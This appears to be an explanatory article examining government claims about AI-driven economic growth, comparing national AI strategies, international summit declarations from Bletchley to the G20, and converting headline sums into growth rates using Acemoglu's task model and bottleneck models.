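Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Imperial College London on 12 October that Britain was crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The official transcript, Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, does not define the term. The benefits he listed were new medicines, care workers with more time for people and more productive businesses, and he gave no figures for any of them. Much of that could come from AI well short of superintelligence.

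Like Trump in Manila, Narayan compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, but he drew a different lesson from it. He said its benefits "were not shared fairly and widely" and that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody enforced them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a state needs institutions with the expertise to act, and he promised that working people would not be left to bear the cost of the change.

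Eleven days before the speech, Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported the minister's call for a middle ground between "boomerism", the belief that AI will make everyone rich, and "doomerism", the belief that it will end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable political stance, because a minister has to consider both the gains and the risks. The October package roughly reflects it by including both an investment fund and a biosecurity laboratory.

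A middle position between expecting growth and expecting danger doesn't work as a forecast, because how much AI will add to output and how dangerous it will be are separate questions. A system capable enough to transform the economy could also be capable enough to do enormous harm, so someone can expect both.

### China's adoption targets

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its main document on "AI Plus" in August 2025. Premier Li Qiang introduced the slogan in 2024 to mean putting AI into everything from factories to health care. The council wants the use of smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also wants the "intelligent economy" to be an important source of growth by 2030, and China to have entered a new stage of economic and social development by 2035.

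These are official targets, so there is no study to trace, and the council attaches no GDP figure to them. The percentage is the weak point because it could mean the share of people who own such a device, the share of firms that use an agent, or an average across industries. If new phones with a built-in assistant count, China could get most of the way to 70% as people replace their old ones, with little change in how anyone works.

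The argument for adoption targets is that governments can influence adoption more directly than productivity. Ministries can buy AI systems, set standards and press state-owned companies to adopt the technology. If Chinese firms use AI well, growth should follow even if nobody predicted how much. But a manager who has to report that her factory uses AI can meet the requirement by installing a chatbot that her staff never use.

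The State Council's 2017 AI plan also set monetary targets for 2030, of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion yuan for related industries. These figures are market sizes, so they have the same drawbacks as Carney's US$4.8 trillion.

### The European Union, India, the Emirates and Singapore

The European Union's best-known figure is for investment. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, three quarters of it pledged by companies and investors. The EU also wants 75% of firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. This is a much easier target than Canada's 60%, because a firm that rents cloud storage can count towards it without using any AI.

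Von der Leyen has also made a claim about more advanced systems. In May 2025 she said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, though people had once thought it would take until 2050. When asked for evidence, the Commission mostly cited public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The forecast has held up better than the evidence the Commission gave for it. Company heads know things that outsiders don't, but they also needed to persuade investors.

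India's first national AI strategy, published by the government think tank NITI Aayog in 2018, quoted an Accenture estimate that AI could raise the country's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. Accenture put the gain at $957 billion in that year. In September 2025 NITI Aayog estimated that faster adoption of AI across industries could add $500 billion to $600 billion by 2035. The newer figure is about 40% lower, even though AI improved greatly in between, but the two estimates use different methods, so the drop doesn't show that AI has fallen short of expectations.

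The United Arab Emirates adopted a strategy in 2019 that was meant to generate up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth, with 2031 as its target year. No study giving this sum can be found. The closest published estimate is by the consultancy PwC, which in 2018 expected AI to contribute $96 billion to the Emirati economy in 2030. That converts to 353 billion dirhams, which has the same digits as the strategy's 335 billion in a different order, though this may be a coincidence.

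Singapore's government made a smaller promise in its December 2023 strategy, to raise the number of AI specialists in the country to 15,000 within about five years. Clingendael's *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes Singapore as strongly emphasizing safety and standards and choosing niches where a small country can keep an edge. The number of specialists is a poor measure of output, but a government can count it and largely control it.

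| Government | Headline figure | Due | Technology | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% of GDP, nearly C$200 billion | No clear date | AI adopted by firms | No study found |
| Canada | 250,000 jobs | 2031 | AI adopted by firms | No study found |
| Canada | 60% of firms using AI | 2034 | AI adopted by firms | Government target |
| Canada (quoting others) | C$187 billion a year | 2030 | Generative AI | Microsoft, with Accenture |
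| United Kingdom | Up to 1.5 points of productivity growth; £47 billion a year | Over ten years | AI, "fully embraced" | IMF |
| China | Use of smart devices and agents above 70%, then 90% | 2027, 2030 | Smart devices and AI agents | Government target |
| European Union | €200 billion of investment | No clear date | Computing centres and AI projects | Company pledges and EU money |
| India, 2018 | 1.3 points of annual growth | 2035 | AI before ChatGPT | Accenture |
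| India, 2025 | $500–600 billion | 2035 | AI adopted by industry | NITI Aayog |
| United Arab Emirates | 335 billion dirhams | 2031 | AI before ChatGPT | No study found |
| Singapore | 15,000 AI specialists | About 2028 | AI in general | Government target |

None of these figures comes from a study of superintelligence. The Emirati figure and the older Indian one predate the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Canada's strategy doesn't mention superintelligence, and its examples are a soil map in Saskatchewan and a hospital system that warns nurses when a patient is about to get worse. Narayan used the word "superintelligence" but gave no figure.

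### What researchers find when they compare strategies

Researchers have compared national AI strategies for years, at first mainly to find out what they contained. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, ran 213 documents from 54 countries through a program that finds groups of words that often appear together. In 2023, Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated plans on attributes that included industries, capacity and governance. It put social inequality and risk under governance, alongside intellectual property, so a plan could score well on governance and still contain little about who gains.

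The most detailed recent count of the goals, approaches and principles in national AI strategies is Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026). They found strategies in 95 countries, dropped those that weren't public or weren't in English, and read the remaining 74 documents by hand. They scored each item 1 if a document contained it and 0 if it didn't, and copied the supporting sentences into a spreadsheet.

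| Element | Strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Growth isn't in the table because Faveri and Bhasin had no separate code for it. The nearest codes are becoming an AI leader and remaining competitive, and a country can do either without growing faster. They had no separate code for distribution either. They coded for benefiting "people and society" and for dealing with changes in the labour market, but neither code records who receives the income. Risk comes under ethics and safety, which nearly every government mentions. However, fewer than 30 strategies focused on legislation and regulation, and Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", meaning ethical language without substance.

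A single sentence on privacy scores the same 1 as a whole chapter, so 68 out of 74 is best read as the number of governments that mentioned ethics. Excluding strategies in other languages also leaves out countries such as Argentina, Chile and Indonesia.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on growth and seven other themes: ethics, regulation, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They used software that scored text by meaning, so two governments could score alike while using different words. The United States and Britain fell into a growth-oriented group with Bangladesh, Brazil and Sweden. China shared a group with India, Japan and Singapore, whose strategies give weight to the economy and public services. These groups don't match the usual division into American, European and Chinese models.

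A government's tone is evidently a poor guide to the size of its promise. The study classed Canada as "balanced", with a lean towards ethics and regulation, in the same group as Germany and Saudi Arabia. It predates "AI for All", which would also be hard to place because it opens with trust and safety but has one of the boldest headline figures. The study put the Emirates in a group that engaged only lightly with all eight themes, including growth, despite the 335 billion dirhams.

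One of the study's two main measures also sets the language of ethics and regulation against the language of growth and innovation. A strategy that uses a lot of both therefore scores near the middle, as does one that uses hardly any of either. The contrast between "boomerism" and "doomerism" has the same problem.

A country's position on the map also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used America's Action Plan of July 2025, and they point out that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere.

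Regional studies show how much the choice of method affects the results. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025), which covers the Gulf states, uses both hand coding and a formula for weighting words. The formula multiplies how often a word occurs in a document by the total number of documents, then divides by the number of documents that contain the word. In a set of six strategies, a word found in only one gets six times the weight there of an equally frequent word found in all six. This is a good way to find what sets one country apart, but it gives less weight to topics every government discusses, probably including growth.

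*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of thirteen African countries and the African Union, used close reading because the documents were too few and too varied for statistical methods. One of its four measures is how far a government presents AI as a driver of economic transformation. The study warns of an "abundance bias" in such texts, whose visionary language may exceed what a state can carry out in the near term. The same caution would apply to claims by the Canadian and Emirati governments.

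Zhumadilov's *How Governments Frame Artificial Intelligence* is the widest survey so far, covering 86 countries and every available strategy from 2017 to 2026. He used language models to extract how each government defines the problem, whom or what it blames and what it proposes, and had people check the results. In his preliminary results, most governments combine several stories about AI, and the most common is about building capacity. Worries about sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology are concentrated among poorer countries and middle powers. Those governments may consider AI worth paying for even if it adds little to growth, because they fear what a foreign supplier could do to them if they had none of their own.

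## Read what was agreed at international meetings

International declarations need the consent of every signatory, whereas Canada's ministers could promise 3% of GDP on their own. The declarations' statements about growth include no rates or dates, and most are milder than what leaders say in speeches. Since 2023, the wording has also shifted from danger towards opportunity, and the United States has pushed hardest for that change.

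### Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi

Britain hosted the first of these meetings, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union signed there opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but most of it is about risk. The signatories, including the United States and China, saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration mentions economic growth once, in a sentence welcoming earlier cooperation. The signatories committed only to identifying the risks they shared, studying them together and developing national policies in response.

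In February 2025, about sixty countries signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris that no longer mentioned catastrophic harm. It listed safety as one of seven qualities they wanted in AI, which should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also hoped that AI would deliver "opportunity for sustainable growth".

Even this text went too far for the United States, which declined to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, though he added that this didn't mean dropping all safety concerns. Britain also declined, but for different reasons. Its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

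The United States did sign the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, as did China, Britain and dozens of other countries. In the passage on security, the signatories stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The trade publication MeriTalk, which quotes the passage, noted that this fitted the Trump administration's views well.

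Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, gave the fullest statement of those views in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He argued that AI can bring "unprecedented prosperity" but that slow adoption is holding productivity back. He said a focus on "speculative risks" makes this worse by protecting established companies and shutting out developing countries, and that each country should therefore make its own rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI", he told the delegates, and he warned them against abandoning AI as many countries had abandoned nuclear power.

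He has a point about established companies. A start-up in Nairobi may pay as much for a safety audit as a large company in California, and is far less able to afford it. But Kratsios also named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on AI adoption in America, and said that policies to protect the public were necessary to earn that trust. By his account, some safety rules help growth. The nuclear comparison also supports both sides. Regulation made reactors more expensive, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned voters against them.

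Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, disagreed with Kratsios at the same summit. He called democratic regulation of AI "essential" (Asianet Newsable, 2026) and urged other countries to develop AI together without the United States or China (ThePrint, *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration*, 2026). India, the host, was closer to the US position, and the two countries issued a joint statement rejecting the "paralysis of fear" (IANS, *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*).

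### Thirty-five signatures and no duties

Four months later, on 25 June 2026, the United States launched its own multilateral text in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain partnership. Thirty-five governments signed it. The signatories are not the same as the members of Pax Silica. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, counted 25 members in August.

In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories "express our desire", "aim to champion", "plan to deepen", "seek to foster" and "endeavor to facilitate". None of these phrases obliges anyone to do anything by any date. The signatories aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment", a phrase that describes a type of rule and includes no estimate of the growth it would bring. They call the technology "artificial intelligence" rather than "superintelligence".

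Second-hand accounts make the declaration sound firmer than its text. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", but they don't promise to avoid strict rules, and a government could sign in good faith while believing that strict testing makes innovation last. IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who chaired the summit, as saying that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", which is closer to MLex's summary than to the text.

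A joint statement that imposes no duties can still restrict its signatories later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica* that by August the United States had drafted a letter warning the 35 governments that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The joint statement contains no such condition. A finance minister who signed to gain investment could find that the country now has fewer suppliers to choose from.

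Two other meetings that summer paid more attention to risk. At Evian in France, the leaders of the Group of Seven told finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The instruction was modest, but it does call for checking whether the productivity gains are real. In July, the United Nations held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes it as the first gathering of all UN members specifically to discuss the subject. In New Delhi, Kratsios had already singled out the dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear".

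### The G20 in North Carolina

The United States chairs the Group of 20 large economies (G20) this year. On 1 and 2 September its Commerce Department and its science office hosted an innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Just before it opened, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, pointed out that the Americans wanted no institution to have the job of writing rules, rather than proposing better ones.

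The G20 members did agree on a joint statement (2026), in which ministers wrote that emerging technologies "will strengthen long-term growth and development" in their countries, on condition that deployment is secure and reliable. This is one of the strongest growth claims that so many governments have accepted. Taken literally, it means a higher long-term growth rate, though the ministers didn't specify how much higher. The condition makes security part of the growth claim, unlike Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. It also makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone disappointed by growth in 2035 could blame insecure deployment.

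The ministers were more careful in the companion document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), where they said only that the same technologies "have the potential" to raise productivity and create jobs. Both texts predate the American renaming order, and the statement uses the term "Artificial Intelligence (AI)".

The ministers agreed that governments should apply each sector's existing rules to new technologies "where appropriate", MeriTalk reported. That qualifier lets the European Union keep its AI Act. Jiji Press' headline, *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026), makes the agreement sound tougher on regulation than it is. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an American group that lobbies for strong patents, praised the ministers for recognising the harm of delaying innovation as well as its risks. This is a fair principle,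 because people are also harmed when a treatment arrives a year late, and a regulator who counts only accidents will move too slowly.

China accepted the statement but rejected parts of a separate one by finance ministers, on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China's delegate, Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, said that China wanted a global AI governance system with broad support, and the UN as the main channel for setting standards, the Chinese outlet Yicai (2026) reported. The hosts held the opposite view on global governance, but both governments could accept the statement because it leaves that question open.

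A year earlier, the G20's AI task force had met in Cape Town, with South Africa in the chair. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) gives equal emphasis to benefits and risks, noting the importance of "optimising the benefits of AI, whilst mitigating risks". That sounds more cautious than Chapel Hill, but a chair's statement is usually the chair's own account of a meeting and carries less weight than a text the members have agreed.

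### One week in September

Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said he hoped the world's documents would adopt the name, and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). CNA reported that he rejected international control as a "globalist scheme". He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", which is hard to reconcile with an offer of shared growth, because if one country wins the technology, the others need a reason to expect benefits as well as costs. Leaders don't vote on each other's speeches in the General Assembly debate, so no other government endorsed any of this.

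The same day, the Dutch government published a call to bring frontier models under control, signed by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and by the European Commission. The signatories wanted AI companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider setting up an international body that would write standards, check compliance and call states together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

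"Consider" is as weak a verb as any in the American texts, but the absence of major governments is a bigger weakness. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Without the United States and China, the signatories have no domestic authority over most frontier developers, although the European Union can set conditions for selling to its 450 million people.

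Still, Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Union, all G20 members, signed the call twenty days after the ministers' statement. They evidently didn't think they had agreed at Chapel Hill to rule out new oversight bodies.

Later that week the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, came to Washington on a state visit. Afterwards the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", but a Chinese document that used the term would be better evidence than one side's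 account.

The channel has gaps, but it is more practical than most of the declarations because someone on each side has to answer it. Growth has little place in the agreement, except as one of the "benefits" to be discussed. Kratsios quickly set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The Kyoto Vision and the Paris call

In early October, at an annual science forum in Japan, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which uses the new American name, Super Intelligence (SI). According to the White House, as reported in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026), ministers recognised that SI was already speeding up research. They pledged to give scientists more access to SI tools, data and computing, and to encourage laboratories to use these tools in their work. They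 also backed new ways of funding science, such as prizes and rapid grants.

The Kyoto Vision is about science, but it bears on economic growth because a lasting speed-up in research could raise the growth rate. Kratsios called SI applied to science the "greatest force in history for democratising research". The ministers made a smaller pledge, on access to computing. It could in principle be checked by counting the researchers who get access, but the ministers set no target number.

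The countries most worried about frontier AI also make growth claims. In November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration on AI safety with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes responsible AI development and the adoption of reliable systems as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress". "Unprecedented" implies a greater effect than even the Industrial Revolution had, and the declaration offers no more evidence for this than Trump did for his claim.

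The declaration's signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering misuse and loss of control, and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also backed independent evaluation overseen by national authorities. The declaration isn't a treaty, and the framework doesn't exist yet, but readers can check in a year whether the results have been published.

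| Government | G20 statement, 2 September | Call for control, 22 September | Kyoto Vision, October | Paris call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
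| Singapore | Not a member | Yes | Yes | No |

A "no" in the table doesn't always mean that a government refused, because the Paris call stayed open for new signatures and some governments may not have been invited to Kyoto. Even so, the governments don't divide into one camp for growth and another for safety. Germany and Singapore asked for mandatory testing in September and endorsed an American text on Super Intelligence two weeks later. These positions are compatible, since a country can want its chemists to have the best tools and also want them tested first.

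### What Trump said in Manila

Trump made his best-known growth claim to ASEAN leaders on 17 November. The English quotations that Magsaysay published are vaguer than the headlines. After a hedged remark that superintelligence would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, Trump added that "so far it seems to be looking like that". He also put it far ahead of the internet. "Bigger" could refer to almost any kind of impact.

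The narrower claim, about the greatest opportunity for economic growth, comes from a Russian paraphrase by РИА Новости, as does Trump's advice to be careful with the technology. Neither should appear in English inside quotation marks. The agency's summary also has Trump saying that AI "could" become the basis for the fastest economic leap since the Industrial Revolution, a qualifier that is easily lost when a claim is translated twice. It translated his "Super Intelligence" back into the ordinary Russian for "artificial intelligence".

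Trump offered to work with ASEAN countries on superintelligence and said it could create jobs and advance science and medicine, according to *Trump offers to work with Asean on superintelligence* (2026), a report in Malaysia's The Star. No ASEAN government signed anything to that effect at the summit, which produced only the principles on online scams. Trump had missed the main ASEAN meeting, and the leaders stayed after the closing ceremony to see him.

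The money came from another meeting in Manila that day, between the leaders of the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia). According to See, Trump said the four countries would launch an AI accelerator and spend more than $85 million on access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific. By Kratsios's figures, the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure this year, or about $80 million an hour.

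Southeast Asian governments have wanted a share of the growth without picking a side. Days before the summit, the Philippine finance secretary, Frederick Go, called on ASEAN countries to cooperate to win more of the global AI business. Singapore signed both the September call and the Kyoto Vision. But on the eve of Trump's arrival, the US government issued a rule to curb remote Chinese access to AI servers in five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia. Unlike the speech, the rule has legal force, and data centres in the region could lose some of their Chinese customers as a result.

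Analysts there were cautious. Joanne Lin of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told See that she didn't expect an outright choice between the two powers, but that the space for neutrality was "becoming increasingly constrained" because chips, cloud services and applications are hard to separate. Kevin Chen of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies expected governments to be guarded, since the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could hinder Trump's foreign policy. In *Trump returns to Manila*, Lin and Arugay (2026) called the visit a win for ASEAN but wanted deeper American engagement. These comments raise doubts about whether the United States will still offer the same terms in two years, but they don't address whether AI will bring growth.

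### From Shenzhen to Miami

Trump went on to Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The trip's most anticipated event was a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, according to The Business Times' *Trump meets regional allies in Manila ahead of China visit* (2026). APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary. In 2025, in Gyeongju, its leaders had adopted an AI initiative that both Washington and Beijing accepted. It is unconfirmed whether the leaders in Shenzhen endorsed any version of Trump's growth claim or used his term for the technology, so the claim should be attributed to him and not to APEC.

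The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The ministers' statement from Chapel Hill was part of the preparation, and the American request for no new oversight bodies has been known since the day that meeting opened. Britain holds the presidency next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc reported. The G20 works by consensus, so he would need the consent of both the American government, which rejects global governance of AI, and China, which says it wants more. Britain has at least not committed itself to either side's texts on oversight, having joined neither the September call nor the Paris declaration in 2025.

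If the leaders in Miami agree on a communiqué, readers can compare it with the Chapel Hill statement and check whether the sentence on growth keeps its condition about secure and reliable deployment. Without that condition, the governments would be promising growth however carelessly companies release the technology. If the communiqué uses "Super Intelligence", governments that have so far signed only texts that say "AI" would be adopting the American term, and they would need to say which systems they meant by it.

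## Turn the claim into a growth rate and check the economics behind it

The figures that governments attach to AI look enormous as sums of money, but most come to between 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is modest and within the range of ordinary economics.

### From a sum to a rate

Canada was producing C$3.44 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product by income account*. The promised C$200 billion is 5.8% of that. If ministers mean that output in the fifth year will be C$200 billion higher than it would have been, AI has to add 1.1 percentage points to growth every year. If they mean the extra output of all five years added together, a gain that builds up evenly would start at C$13 billion and reach C$67 billion, or 1.9% of GDP, in the fifth year. That takes only 0.4 points of extra growth a year.

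The strategy supports the smaller claim, since its 3% of GDP can match the C$200 billion only if the sum covers several years, as Hemmadi and Osman reported. The two figures roughly match under an assumption that ministers haven't published. If AI adds nothing for two years and then raises GDP by 1%, 2% and 3% in the next three, the extra output totals C$197 billion, measured at the GDP of late 2025, which was probably the latest figure officials had while drafting.

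On that reading, AI adds an average of 0.6 percentage points a year. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026* (2026) puts Canada's real GDP growth for the quarter at 0.5%, a pace of about 2% a year. Raising annual growth from 2% to 2.6% would be a real achievement for any government, though few voters would notice the difference from one year to the next.

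The same arithmetic works for the other headline figures, again assuming that gains build up evenly.

| Claim | How to read it | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada: C$200 billion | Extra output in the fifth year | 1.1 points |
| Canada: C$200 billion | Total over five years | 0.4 points |
| Canada: 3% of GDP | Extra output in the fifth year | 0.6 points |
| Britain: up to 1.5 points | As stated | 1.5 points |
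| Britain: £47 billion a year | Average over ten years | 0.3 points |
| India: $500–600 billion | Extra output in 2035 | 0.8 points |
| Emirates: 335 billion dirhams | Extra output in 2031 | 1.3 points |
| Emirates: 335 billion dirhams | Total over twelve years | 0.2 points |

The Indian rate compares the gain with an economy of about $6.6 trillion, which NITI Aayog expected for 2035 at the current pace of growth. The Emirati rate uses today's GDP of roughly 2 trillion dirhams.

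### How fast the Industrial Revolution was

Trump's comparison includes no sum to convert into a growth rate, but growth in the historical period he refers to was slow. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated in 1992 that British output grew by about 1.4% a year between 1780 and 1801 and by about 1.9% a year over the next three decades. Much of that came from population growth, and output per person rose by only about 0.5% a year in the later period. Earlier historians had put total growth after 1801 at about 3% a year, but Crafts and Harley showed that those estimates gave too much weight to cotton, which was growing much faster than most of the economy.

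| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (British output per person, 1801–1831) | 139 years | 1.1 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

During the Industrial Revolution, annual growth in British output per person rose from about 0.2% in the late eighteenth century to about 1% in the mid-nineteenth. American growth is already faster than that, so a fairer comparison with AI uses the change in growth rather than the rate itself. An equal rise in percentage points would take a modern economy from 2% to just under 3%. An equal multiple would take it from 2% to 10%, a rate that large countries have reached only while catching up with richer ones, as China did.

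A third reading of "greatest since the Industrial Revolution" only requires AI to surpass the inventions that came in between, such as electricity and the computer. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that none of those inventions raised the long-run rate. He thinks a lasting acceleration is quite possible this time. But he also raises the possibility, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains, that the economy needed those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. In that case, AI could be the main source of growth for the next thirty years without making growth any faster.

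Information technology is a useful precedent. The White House economists cite a 2010 estimate that it had raised American GDP by about 14%. That is a very large gain, but it hardly shows on a chart of growth since 1870.

### Model one: tasks times savings

The simplest model of AI and growth comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, treats the economy as a long list of tasks and calculates:

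gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Under Hulten's theorem, a cost saving on a task raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of total costs. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.1% less. Acemoglu puts the affected share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%, so TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1% a year. Including the extra investment firms would make in response, he expects GDP to be 0.9 to 1.6% higher after a decade.

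His inputs are now old. His estimate that AI could speed up about 20% of tasks comes from a 2023 study of language models by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. A study of computer vision published in January 2024 suggested that automation would be profitable for only 23% of such tasks, which reduces the share to 4.6%. His estimate of the cost saving on those tasks comes from two experiments with early chatbots, one on writers and one on customer-service agents, in which AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the saving in total cost is 14.4%.

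Anyone redoing the calculation in December 2026 should change at least the first input. The 2023 study also estimated that AI could speed up 47 to 56% of tasks once developers had built software around the models. That software now exists in the form of AI agents. The other two inputs are harder to update. The table's last column assumes, without measurements, that automation is cost-effective for half of the exposed tasks and halves their labour costs. These values were chosen to show what a strong version of the current technology would do.

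| | Acemoglu's inputs | New exposure figure only | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could speed up | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those where it pays | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 14.4% | 27% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07% | 0.16% | 0.65% |

The strong version gives ten times Acemoglu's result, so his low number reflects the chatbots of 2023 more than the method. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel had already questioned his inputs in 2024 and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year. But even the strong version leaves growth under 3%. No plausible inputs would produce a second Industrial Revolution in this model, because it counts savings on work people already do and leaves out new products and faster research.

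Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that works best for small changes. When AI makes a large part of the economy's work nearly free, the tasks it can't do matter much more.

### Model two: bottlenecks

Suppose a bakery has five bakers and five bookkeepers, and needs both kinds of work. If AI takes over the accounts at no cost and the bookkeepers learn to bake, the bakery makes twice as much bread. Better accounting software can't increase output any further. More generally, if half of all necessary work becomes free and nothing can replace people in the rest, output at most doubles.

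Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. The fullest version is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, who write total output Y as a combination of the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe, so extra flour is useless without more eggs. As long as σ is below 1, an infinite amount of some tasks still gives only finite output. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

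The ceiling depends on σ and on what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. From the formula, if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) when those people stay idle, and by (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)) when they all move to the remaining tasks. For half of all work, the results are:

| Elasticity σ | Displaced people stay idle | Displaced people all move to other tasks |
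|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | No gain | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

So the bakery's output is limited to a doubling only if the recipe is fixed. The 1.19 in the table matches an illustration from Jones, quoted by Conversable Economist, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. A modest change in σ turns that rise into a doubling, and retraining the displaced workers can add as much again, yet readers often take the 19% as a forecast.

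The effect on growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. A 19% gain adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if it arrives over ten years and 0.6 if it takes thirty. Jones expects it to take decades and cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American military held desert races for them.

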